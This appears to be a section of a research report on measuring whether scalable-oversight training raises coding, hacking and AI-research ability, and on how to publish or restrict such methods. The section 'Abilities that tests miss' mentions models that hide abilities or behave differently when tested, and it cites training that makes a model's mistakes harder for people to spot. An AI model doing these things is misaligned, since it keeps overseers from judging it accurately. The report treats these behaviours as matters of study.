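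Comparisons of finished models make a single score look more useful for measuring side effects than it is, because finished models tend to differ in every skill at once. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings from tests of the same capability, such as reasoning, often agreed no more closely than rankings from tests of different capabilities.

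The pattern can change when developers give one model extra training. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, tested public models that other teams had trained to do well on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software. The models had to write a function from its description, complete a half-written one, or repair a broken one, using code from Django, the project that supplies 46% of the SWE-bench Verified problems. The SWE-bench training brought little or no improvement on these tasks, or on the separate problems in LiveCodeBench. Shibaev and colleagues ran the Django tests without the agent software that such models normally use, which may have hidden part of the gain. Even so, the result suggests that coding skill can improve on one kind of task and hardly at all on another in the same codebase.

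A coding score is weak evidence of how well a model can do research or hack. A model can get better at writing programs that pass their tests without getting better at noticing that a function for opening files gives access to folders it shouldn't. It can also improve on short problems and still lose track of an experiment after a few hours. *APTBench* (2025) found that scores on general benchmarks, including one that tests short programs, poorly predicted how well models worked as agents.

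### The correlation test and its critics

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Center for AI Safety, is the best-known attempt to separate safety progress from capability progress. It tested whether scores on safety benchmarks simply rise as models become more capable. The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, put every benchmark on the same scale, and used principal component analysis to give each model one capability score, which captured 71% of the variation. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

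About half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability, including two datasets common in scalable oversight experiments. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had a correlation of 77.7%, and QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts, had a correlation of 88.8%. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at only 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that many scalable oversight methods tend to be repackaged capability research.

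That conclusion goes further than the test can support. The test shows that more capable models answer GPQA questions better, as expected. An oversight experiment usually holds the models constant and asks whether a judge does better with a critic's help, and we can't infer the result of that comparison from the correlation. Ren and colleagues consider holding the model constant a weak safeguard, because later researchers tend to drop the practice once a benchmark becomes popular. This is a good reason to distrust safety leaderboards, but a weaker reason to distrust a single controlled study.

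The test is also badly suited to coding. None of the 12 capability benchmarks involves writing a program, so a method that improved only coding would look almost unrelated to capability. For hacking, the study included multiple-choice questions on hazardous cyber security knowledge. More capable models did much better on these (a correlation of 86%), but the questions don't test whether a model can find a flaw in unfamiliar code.

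One reader raised a more general problem in the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post that presented the study. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety work, so the two could be correlated without either causing the other. The reader added that anyone could lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models with special safety training. A co-author agreed that the correlations do not show a causal connection, and thought the method made most sense within one class or family of models.

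The choice of models can greatly change the measured correlation. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, measured how often models correctly cleared harmless records of an agent's behaviour. This rate had a correlation of 0.85 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, across the first nine models they tested, but 0.16 across 20 models.

### Measures of research automation

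*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published in March 2026, proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and of the consequences. Five come from experiments, two from staff surveys, three from a company's daily operations and four from facts about its organisation, such as headcount and spending on computing power. The measures are meant to track a company or the whole industry, but five of the 14 could also help to assess an oversight method. The feasibility ratings in the table come from the paper.

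| Measure | What researchers would record | Use for an oversight method | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI performance on research tasks | Scores on tasks such as replicating a paper | Compares models trained with and without the method | High |
| Trials with people | Results of people alone, AI alone and mixed teams on the same tasks | Tests whether a critic speeds up a human researcher | Moderate |
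| Staff surveys | Researchers' estimates of their own speed-up, by task and team | Compares safety teams with other teams | High |
| Use of time | Hours spent on each activity, from tracking software | Estimates the share of research that coding skill can speed up | Moderate |
| Reviews of past defects | Share of AI-written code and analyses with faults, and when people found them | Tests whether a critic catches errors that would have spoiled results | Low to moderate |

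The last two would measure the share of researchers' time that coding takes and the share of safety results with errors that a good reviewer would find. Both numbers are missing from the arguments for and against special caution.

Company-wide metrics change for many reasons at once, such as a new model or more chips. To isolate the effect of its critic, a company could give the critic to a randomly chosen half of its teams and compare them with the rest after a few months. An outside safety team can't run this experiment, so it has to rely on task suites.

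### Task suites and their limits

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* lists SWE-bench, MLE-Bench, RE-Bench and PaperBench as the main current tests of AI research ability. Most of their tasks are software engineering. Real research has vaguer goals, slower feedback and more coordination between people, so according to the paper, a high score can show that automation is getting closer but not how close it is. Some tasks come from public sources that models may have seen in training. The tests also evaluate AI systems working alone, although much research is a collaboration between people and AI.

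These faults are less serious in a comparison of two copies of one model. If both copies saw some of the answers in their original training, both scores are too high, but the difference between them may still be accurate. It is also easy to give both copies the same agent software, the program that lets a model run commands and edit files, so that differences in software don't affect the comparison. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) estimates this software's contribution separately from the model's, which suggests that the software affects scores.

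Saturation is harder to get around. If the ordinary model already scores close to 100% on a suite, the suite can't show a gain. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations by early 2026. Models had solved AISI's Zero Energy simulation by the end of the year in which it was meant to stay unsolved. A small team has the opposite problem, because its models may have 4 or 8 billion parameters and fail every hard task. An old suite that is too easy for frontier models may suit it better.

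A model may score badly on cyber test suites because it refuses tasks. If oversight training makes the model more willing to discuss security flaws, its score will rise even if its skill hasn't changed. Researchers should therefore count refusals separately from failed attempts.

### A matched comparison

The following design is this report's own proposal, and no published study appears to have carried it out in full. It borrows from Ruan and colleagues, who compared training on a mixture of judging and writing exercises with the same amount of ordinary training.

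1. Take one open-weight coding model and make ten copies.
2. Write down which tasks will measure the side effects, how to score them and how large a gain would matter.
3. Train five copies with the oversight method, for example by rewarding programs that a weak judge approves after reading a critic's comments.
4. Train the other five on the same problems with the reward a company would otherwise use. Count the computing power that the judge and critic consumed, and let these copies train for longer to use the same total.
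5. Test every copy on the same unseen tasks, with the same agent software, time limits and number of attempts.
6. Report the difference between the two groups separately for each skill, with its uncertainty.

The fourth step, choosing the comparison group, determines what the result means. If that group gets no training, the oversight method will be credited with everything the model learned from extra practice. The group should instead be trained with an ordinary reward, which should come from tests where good ones exist. Otherwise, a company would probably ask its strongest model to grade the programs, so the comparison group should be rewarded the same way. Any remaining difference is the part of the gain that oversight research itself adds.

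Ten copies are necessary because two copies trained in exactly the same way will, by chance, end up with slightly different scores. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of about 1 point, an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference requires roughly five copies per group, however many tasks each copy attempts.

The table lists four skills to test. The differences are invented to show what a report might look like. The intervals are calculated for one copy from each group, assuming the two get different results on 25% of tasks. Variation between copies would widen the intervals.

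| Skill | Test | Shared tasks | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy | A weak judge assesses the programs that each copy wrote | 2,000 | +8.0 | +5.8 to +10.2 |
| Code writing | New problems with hidden tests | 5,000 | +1.5 | +0.1 to +2.9 |
| Research engineering | Long tasks, such as repairing and running an experiment | 60 | +3.0 | −10 to +16 |
| Vulnerability finding | Old code with flaws that developers have since fixed, mixed with sound code | 1,000 | +4.0 | +0.9 to +7.1 |

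Judge accuracy measures the benefit. Researchers should test it on programs the model writes after training, because Wen and colleagues found that training can make a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. In this invented case, the method makes programs much easier to judge, but it improves vulnerability finding more than code writing. A study that tested only code writing would therefore have understated the hacking risk. The result for research engineering is nearly useless, even though AI research is one of the two reasons for caution.

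Tests of judging and of vulnerability finding both need to report hits and false alarms separately. Wang, Han and colleagues found that a model calling every record unsafe would have scored 0.69 on one benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models they tested.

Also testing an unrelated skill, such as summarising, would show whether the gain is specific to code. Readers can then apply their own weights from the weighted-sum model. For a critic that people use directly, the models need no training. One copy of the model revises its programs using the critic's comments, and the other spends the same computing power checking its own work.

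### How many tasks it takes

Small differences between models' scores are often noise. *evalci* (2026), which describes a statistics library for evaluations, notes that a 2-point gap on a few thousand questions is frequently within the range of chance. It re-analysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

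Suppose the ordinary copy solves 50% of coding tasks and the copy trained with the oversight method solves 52%. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does. The number of tasks required is then

tasks = 7.85 × variance / gap²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which comes from those two percentages, and the gap is 0.02.

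If each copy attempts a separate set of tasks, the variance is 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.48, or about 0.50, and each copy needs about 9,800 tasks. Many of these tasks are needed only because one copy might receive easier tasks by chance.

Giving both copies the same tasks removes that problem, which is why *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question. Tasks that both copies solve, or both fail, add nothing to the gap between them. If the new copy alone solves 6% of tasks and the ordinary one alone solves 4%, they disagree on 10% and the gap is 2 percentage points. The variance of the per-task difference is the rate of disagreement minus the square of the gap, or just under 0.10, so about 1,950 shared tasks are enough to detect the gap.

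Assuming disagreement on only 10% of tasks is optimistic. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference is typically close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the pass rate. At a pass rate of 50%, the variance is 0.25, so the models would disagree on about a quarter of tasks and the comparison would require 4,900 tasks. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found a similar saving on a public leaderboard, where testing models on the same questions reduced the number of questions required by a median factor of 2.15.

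| Gain to detect, from a 50% pass rate | Separate tasks, per model | Shared tasks, 25% disagreement | Shared tasks, 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 17,400 | 8,700 | 3,500 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 4,900 | 1,950 |
| 5 points | 1,560 | 780 | 310 |

The first row matters because 1.5 points is the gain that Ruan and colleagues measured in their smaller model.

Attempting each task several times can reduce the number of tasks needed. A model with an even chance of solving a task will get different results on two attempts half the time, and averaging over several attempts removes much of this luck. In an example from Wang that resembles the matched design, two training runs on SWE-bench Verified started from the same model, and luck in the models' answers produced about six times as much error as the choice of tasks. At that ratio, the benchmark's 500 tasks would be enough to detect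 a 2-point gain if each copy attempted every task about 13 times. Each copy would make 6,500 attempts instead of 4,900, but on about a tenth as many tasks. The saving may be smaller on other benchmarks, as it was on another coding benchmark that Wang examined.

*Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) shows how much repeating runs can help in security tests. The researchers planted artificial 2-point effects in an agent's results. A standard test on one run per group found 12.8% of them, while a different test on six runs per group found 74.5%.

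Two complications raise the number of tasks needed again. Tasks from the same codebase resemble one another, so 500 tasks from 12 projects contain less information than 500 unrelated ones. When Kotawala allowed for this kind of similarity on a general-knowledge benchmark, there was too little data to separate six of the nine pairs of neighbouring ranks, up from four. Testing four skills also increases the risk of at least one false alarm. Keeping that overall risk at 5% takes a stricter standard, which requires about 40% more tasks for each skill.

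### What a small team can do

Few safety teams have 4,900 suitable tasks, let alone the computing power to train ten copies of a model. With 500 shared tasks and one attempt at each, a team's interval extends about 4.4 points either side of its result. If the team measures no difference, the method could still have raised coding scores by 4 points. A small study's finding of "no significant effect on capabilities" is therefore weak assurance, and the interval is much more informative.

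Such a team should aim to rule out a large gain. If the method has no real effect, about 780 shared tasks give an 80% chance of excluding a gain of 5 points. That may be good enough for AI research, since a gain of a point or two on short problems speeds up research very little. Excluding a 5-point gain is less reassuring for hacking, where small improvements in reliability can compound over a long attack. A team that can make only one precise measurement in addition to judge accuracy should probably measure vulnerability finding if its method trains critics, and code writing if the method supplies rewards.

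Several teams can also use the same tasks and combine their results, if they record the results for each task and not just an average. But this works only if they tested nearly the same method. Twenty small studies of twenty different methods might show that oversight training usually helps coding a little, but the effect of each method would still be unknown.

### Cost

Research engineering is the most expensive skill to test. Kirgis and colleagues allowed $3,000 of model use for each open-ended research question. At that rate, testing one copy from each group on twenty questions would cost $120,000, and the interval would still be about 44 points wide if answers were graded only pass or fail. Grading partial progress or measuring how much faster a model makes a program run would help, because such scores carry more information than a pass or a fail.

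A team could save money by testing in stages, starting with code writing and vulnerability finding and paying for research tasks only if the model improves at one of these by more than an amount chosen in advance. But skills don't always improve together. A method might improve a model's judgement about experiments without changing its scores on short programs, and the first stage would miss this. Teams should therefore test methods that reward research judgement on the research tasks from the start. For most other methods, staging is a reasonable compromise, and a company that wants to adopt the method can pay for the larger study.

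### Abilities that tests miss

A model may be able to do more than a test shows. Better agent software or more attempts may bring out skills that the test missed, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. A low score on vulnerability finding is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe to release.

The matched comparison measures only the difference between two groups, so an ability that stays equally hidden in both does not affect it. The comparison can mislead, however, if the oversight method itself changes how much of its ability the model shows. This is a real possibility with weak-to-strong supervision, whose purpose is to draw out what a strong model already knows. The method could then appear to create an ability that anyone could have brought out with a little ordinary training.

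To check whether the method added an ability or revealed an existing one, researchers can run the main test, give every copy of the model the same short training on the skill, and test again. If the gap between copies closes, the method mostly revealed an existing ability. That still helps a user who can't train the model, but it gives little to an attacker who can. If the gap remains, the method probably added some ability. This check can fail if a model deliberately hides its abilities, though the small models that most safety teams train are less likely to do so than frontier models.

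### The danger of better tests

A good test of a dangerous skill can also be used to train that skill. Any test suite that automatically scores vulnerability finding or AI research can supply a reward signal. Ren and colleagues argue that benchmarks direct effort and money, because researchers compete to raise the scores. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* distinguishes tests that diagnose whether a model has reached some level of ability from tests whose scores researchers try to raise. The distinction depends on how people use a test, and its developers can't control that once the test is public.

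Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* says that evaluations in domains critical to national security, such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, belong in secured laboratories working with governments. It encourages outside researchers to build more evaluations of other abilities, including novel research. This division is awkward if automated AI research is itself one of the main dangers, because a suite of realistic research tasks with reliable automatic scores might be more valuable to a company racing to automate its research than to the safety team that built it.

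Side-effect studies can mostly avoid the danger. They need to detect a difference between two models, and existing tasks are hard and realistic enough for that. To test vulnerability finding, they can use flaws that developers have already fixed and check whether the model identifies them, without asking for an exploit. Companies also have plenty of coding tasks already, so another thousand ordinary ones would add little. The objection is much stronger against building a new automatically scored suite for research judgement or complete cyberattacks. A small safety team should leave that to a body such as AISI, which can keep the tasks private, and ask it to test both groups of models on them.

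## What to publish, and to whom

Few people outside the body that runs a dangerous test suite need it, so keeping it private does little harm. Withholding an oversight method does more harm, because safety researchers elsewhere can't use or check a method they have never heard of. But a typical paper has several parts that help different people, and researchers can decide separately whether to publish each one.

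### The parts and who gains from them

Suppose a safety team trains a critic to find bugs in code. The idea might fit in one sentence: reward the critic whenever a program revised on its advice passes its tests. The training recipe adds the details needed to make the idea work, such as having the critic imitate good critiques before the rewards begin. The code runs the training, and the data are the buggy programs the critic learned from. The trained critic is a file of parameters (its weights) that anyone with suitable hardware can run.

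Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication matters most to people who can apply a piece of knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. They call this range of ability the Goldilocks zone, and it differs for each part of a release. An insight mainly helps very capable groups that were close to finding it. Code mainly helps less capable groups, because experts could rewrite it from the paper. Weights help people who can't afford to train the model.

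The table applies this reasoning to a coding critic. Its entries are judgements, not measurements.

| Part | Leading developers | Open-weight developers a few months behind | Attackers | Defenders | Outside safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Some gain, if they had missed it | Some gain | Almost none | Almost none | Large: they can build on it |
| Training recipe | Small: they must adapt it to larger models | Large: it spares them failed experiments | Small, except for well-funded groups | Small, except for security companies | Large |
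| Code and data | Small: they have their own | Moderate | Small, unless the data include unfixed flaws | Small | Large: they can check the results |
| Trained critic | Almost none, if their own models are stronger | Moderate: they can train on its verdicts | Large | Large | Large: they can test it directly |

Leading developers may gain little from any one paper, but they can use everything outsiders publish while keeping their own methods secret. In a video for investors, partly transcribed by the programmer Willison (2026), Anthropic describes "compute multipliers" as a competitive advantage that is hard to replicate. These are methods for training an equally capable model with less computing power. Publishing a recipe is therefore more likely to help the developers just behind the leaders catch up, which may put more pressure on the leaders to hurry.

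### Whether a critic helps attack or defence

In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, a publication helps attackers if they can apply the knowledge and would not have obtained it anyway. The same two conditions apply to defenders, but their gain also depends on whether an effective remedy exists and how easily it spreads.

Fields differ greatly in this last respect. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the fix to users automatically. In 2003, by contrast, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Shevlane and Dafoe think misuse of AI is often more like the problem with the locks. For example, criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe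 tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and does so more often than publishing software flaws.

A coding critic is a product of AI research, but it finds software flaws, so it belongs nearer the favourable end of their scale than most of the AI systems they had in mind. However, in ordinary disclosure, a researcher who finds a single flaw can warn the software's owner before telling anyone else, whereas a team that releases a critic can't warn the owners of every program in which someone might use it to find a flaw. Whether release favours defenders therefore depends on how quickly fixes reach users.

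Shevlane and Dafoe also recommend judging a line of research by the models it is likely to lead to, not by the weaknesses of one model. OpenAI's researchers were probably right in 2024 that CriticGPT was too weak at finding bugs to affect computer security, but by late 2026 OpenAI had a model that found 81 serious flaws in Firefox. That model was not a direct descendant of CriticGPT, so publishing the CriticGPT research may have contributed very little to it. Still, an assessment of CriticGPT alone could not have shown where research on automated bug-finding was heading.

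Their framework is much less helpful on AI research automation, because it covers deliberate misuse but not the wider effects of a technology's spread, such as military instability. A critic that speeds up AI research can do harm without any attacker, and no software update would slow the research down again. An appendix extends the framework to careless users, who might include a developer that automates its research without adequate safeguards. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, regards the balance between attack and defence for such systems as unsettled and notes that no public benchmark measures it. A team could therefore have good security reasons to release a critic without knowing whether its effect on AI research made the release a mistake.

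Shevlane and Dafoe's framework includes a rule that applies to the objection that coding gains would have arrived anyway. They accept that a publication matters less if attackers would have made the discovery themselves, but they don't think researchers should justify publishing by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. On this view, a team may consider that large companies have probably built a similar critic in private, but not that a rival laboratory is about to post one online.

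### Full release, and how much a delay buys

Full release lets anyone, including defenders and safety researchers with no contacts at a large company, check a method, improve it or use it on their own systems. The main argument against full release is that nobody can reverse it. It also helps every developer, whatever their safeguards.

Anthropic released the code and datasets of its automated alignment researchers in full. The study used two small open-weight models, and Anthropic puts the cost of the agents' work at about $18,000, so a modestly funded group could have done something similar. The release includes the different starting points that Anthropic gave its agents to stop them all pursuing the same idea, and these could be of some use to anyone automating AI research. The risk was probably small and outside researchers gained a good deal, but this is a weak precedent for releasing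 a critic that can find serious flaws in widely used software.

How much outsiders gain depends on whether they check the work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none of which cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim. The sample is tiny and only one person classified the papers. But if the pattern is typical, publishing code allows outsiders to check the work but doesn't make such checks common.

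A delay gives defenders time to prepare. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it worried about mass-produced fake text. Two master's students built and published their own version, partly to show that a determined attacker could do the same. A delay helps only while other people lack a comparable model, so its value depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the most capable ones:

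time by which release helps attackers = open-weight lag − delay

If the delay is longer than the lag, the result is zero. The UK AI Security Institute's comparison of GLM-5.2 with earlier models suggests a lag of about four months on narrow hacking tasks. At that lag, releasing a critic after a one-month delay would still give attackers the tool three months before they would otherwise have a comparable one, and a six-month delay would remove the effect. The lag could well be longer for harder skills, such as carrying out a complete attack. Publishing the recipe immediately could shorten the lag, because open-weight developers could train a similar critic during the delay.

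A team can use the delay to give chosen defenders the critic first. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this as a race. The defenders get a head start only if they put their protection in place before capable attackers obtain a substitute and before the public release. If both of these times are random, with a constant chance of success at every moment, then

chance of a head start = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

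Here μ is the rate at which defenders finish, λ is the rate at which attackers obtain a substitute, and τ is the delay in years. An average time of three months corresponds to a rate of 4 a year. Commey assumes a baseline λ of 0.95, which means attackers need a little over a year on average, but doesn't claim to have measured it. The table uses that value with invented figures for defenders.

| Average time defenders need | Six-month delay | One-year delay |
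|---|---|---|
| Three months | 74% | 80% |
| One year | 32% | 44% |

Doubling the delay helps much less than having faster defenders. A safety team that delays releasing its critic should therefore use the time to help maintainers fix the flaws the critic finds, because a delay without fixes only postpones the harm.

### Keeping back the critic, or everything

A team can also publish the idea, recipe and code but keep the trained critic private. Safety researchers can then learn from the work, while an attacker who can't train a model has no critic to run. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), for example, describes a method that uses deliberately unsafe components, but withholds the weights of those components. The underlying models and datasets are public, so anyone able to do the training could probably recreate the components, and withholding the weights mainly stops casual misuse.

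For a coding critic, this option does more to limit hacking than to slow AI research, because developers can still follow the recipe and train on their own critic's verdicts. A team worried mainly about faster AI research would have to withhold the recipe, which safety researchers elsewhere most need in order to use the method.

Withholding code or prompts is not a sign that researchers have thought carefully about the risks. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) surveyed 54 papers on AI agents that carry out hacking tasks. Half released their code or prompts. Of those, 70% acknowledged that the work could be misused, compared with 44% of the papers that withheld them. In the papers that withheld code or prompts, the survey found no other concrete precaution.

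Complete secrecy is the only option that keeps both the idea and the details of a method from other developers. It is hard to maintain because a skilled team may be able to reproduce a technique from even a vague description. Its effects also depend heavily on who keeps the secret. If a university group never publishes a method, no other developer can use it to improve its models' coding or its supervision of them. A leading company that keeps the same method secret can still use it to speed up its own research, while outsiders can't look for the method's faults or check the company's claims about safety.

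### Vetted access

OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly limited their strongest hacking models to vetted users. OpenAI launched its programme in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that by April the company was relying less on limiting what its models could do and more on verifying who used them, and that it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

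OpenAI later divided approved users into two tiers. It offers most defenders Daybreak Blue, which provides general models with safeguards suited to defensive work such as reviewing code for security flaws. Daybreak Red provides models specially trained for tasks such as testing exploits. When GPT-6 Cyber appeared in November 2026, only selected Red customers could use it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI opened the previous model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, to all Red customers on the same day. The programme therefore vets customers and also gives each new model to a small group of them before the rest.

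Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to the partners in Project Glasswing and later extended the project to about 150 more organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a wider system in which security teams and life scientists apply for access through separate verification programmes. By default, Anthropic keeps data from their use of Mythos models for 30 days to check for misuse. Access has also depended on the US government. Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored it to a set of American organisations only after the government approved.

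A company that hosts a model can monitor its use and withdraw access, but it can do neither once people have downloaded the weights. The main objection to vetting users is that it may hold back defenders more than attackers. Well-funded attackers could steal the model, train a copy on its answers or use a foreign equivalent, whereas a volunteer who maintains a small software project probably can't. Under the rates Commey assumes, 61% of sophisticated attackers would have a substitute after a year of restricted access, compared with 50% of ordinary defenders.

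That is not enough to justify general release. Amateur attackers have few other ways to get a comparable model, so general release would give them nearly the full benefit of it. When Commey varied the assumptions, each policy he compared, including controlled access, a head start for defenders and immediate open release, came out best under some of them. Commey's model is most useful as a list of what to estimate: how soon each group would get a substitute, how much release would add to what the group can already do, and how many new users release would enable.

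Restricting a safety team's ordinary coding critic to vetted users would achieve little if it is worse at finding vulnerabilities than a model already available to the public. Anthropic lets every user of Claude Fable 5.1, its general-access model, look for vulnerabilities in source code, as a coding critic does, although it blocks riskier security work. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic can monitor and block users of Fable 5.1, while a safety team can't monitor or block a critic's users once it has released the weights.

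### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

These access programmes are meant to separate defensive from offensive security work. Anthropic tried to separate frontier AI development from other programming when it released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026, Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Claude Fable 5 for everyone else. Fable 5 had openly declared safeguards for cyber security and biology. It also had a safeguard for requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as help with the systems that train large models or with the design of AI chips.

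Users would not be able to see this safeguard, according to the original system card, Anthropic's report on its safety tests (Willison quotes the passage). Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful by modifying the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity or adjusting a small number of its parameters. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

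Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the announcement "appalling", and that critics feared it would obstruct academic research. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that a company worried about recursive self-improvement should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it, which was the opposite of what Anthropic was doing. Howard added that he did not himself want to slow self-improvement.

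Anthropic decided within two days to stop hiding the safeguard. In a statement reproduced in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner, with few false alarms. It said that choosing the hidden one was the wrong trade-off and apologised.

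The restriction itself remains. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) describes a classifier, a program that sorts requests by topic, which still checks for attempts to accelerate frontier AI development. Anthropic's apps now send flagged requests to an older Opus model and notify the user. Software that connects directly to Fable 5 receives a refusal with a reason, unless its developer has arranged for another model to take over.

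The 0.03% estimate suggests that a company can restrict some specialised AI development without disturbing most programmers, but it doesn't show how accurately the restriction picks out the right requests. Fortune (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that users might see more false alarms after the change, and the revised system card says the company had put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner.

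False alarms are hard to avoid when the targeted requests are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 out of a million requests concern frontier development. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest would flag 270 requests correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so nearly four-fifths of its flags would be wrong.

The targets Anthropic chose are also unusually easy to recognise. Few people outside AI companies build systems for training a model across thousands of chips. But much of the coding in AI research, such as diagnosing crashes, speeding up programs and plotting results, looks like any other programming. A classifier given one such request often can't distinguish a student project from a frontier experiment. A developer can withhold help with a few specialised tasks, but it probably can't give ordinary programmers a general coding gain without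 giving it to AI researchers too.

The safeguard also left Anthropic free to use the model for its own frontier research. The company said it was concerned that the model might speed up developers with weaker safeguards, although it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and a heading elsewhere in the system card calls the original measures "competitive use safeguards". There were both safety and commercial reasons for the restriction, so outsiders had no good way to tell how much each had mattered. A company that withholds an oversight method will face the same suspicion, and could reduce it by letting an outside body examine its reasons.

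### Deciding before the results are in

Companies describe in some detail who may use their models, but formal rules for publishing methods are much harder to find. One conference checklist, reproduced in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), has a question where authors who release high-risk models or data describe their safeguards, such as usage guidelines, access restrictions or filters. Only their best effort is expected. The paper proposes a change to how developers train models, and its authors answered that the question did not apply because they were releasing no new model or dataset. That is a fair reading, so the rule does not cover an idea or a training recipe, even one that speeds up AI research.

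Navaie has proposed a broader code of practice for conferences, funders and laboratories. It includes four levels of disclosure, intended to balance openness against the need to protect dangerous information and commercial secrets. It also includes a procedure for settling disputes about what is dangerous.

Another proposal is that anyone doing dual-use safety research should commit in advance to a policy for handling risky findings and invite others to look for holes in their plans, in public if the idea is safe to discuss. Deciding early is sensible because once a researcher has found a powerful method, they will want credit for it and a company will want to use it.

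For a coding critic, such a policy could build on the matched comparison of models trained with and without the method. The team might promise to publish everything if the tests rule out a gain of more than 5 points in finding vulnerabilities. Otherwise, the team would withhold the recipe and the critic for up to six months while a body such as the UK AI Security Institute examined them. The policy should also name who makes the final decision, so that it isn't left to the people with the most to gain from publishing.

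Any such threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, and nobody could force the team to respect it. The policy would also achieve little if nine of ten groups working on similar critics adopted it, because the tenth could still publish. Conferences and funders can set a common rule more easily than single teams can, since they can make it a condition of acceptance or funding.

The three positions on coding gains differ most on publishing the recipe and the trained critic. The table shows what someone holding each position would probably choose for a critic that improved both coding and vulnerability finding by several points in tests.

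| Part | Coding gains deserve special caution | Coding gains need no special caution | The side effects are worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Full release, unless it suggests a new way to automate AI research | Full release | Full release |
| Training recipe | Sharing with vetted safety teams only | Full release | Full release, so that safety teams everywhere can use it |
| Code and data | Sharing with vetted safety teams only | Full release | Full release of the code; delayed release of data on unfixed flaws |
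| Trained critic | No release of the weights; hosted access for vetted defenders | Full release if open-weight models are already as good at hacking; otherwise vetted access, as for any other model | Delayed release, with defenders first |
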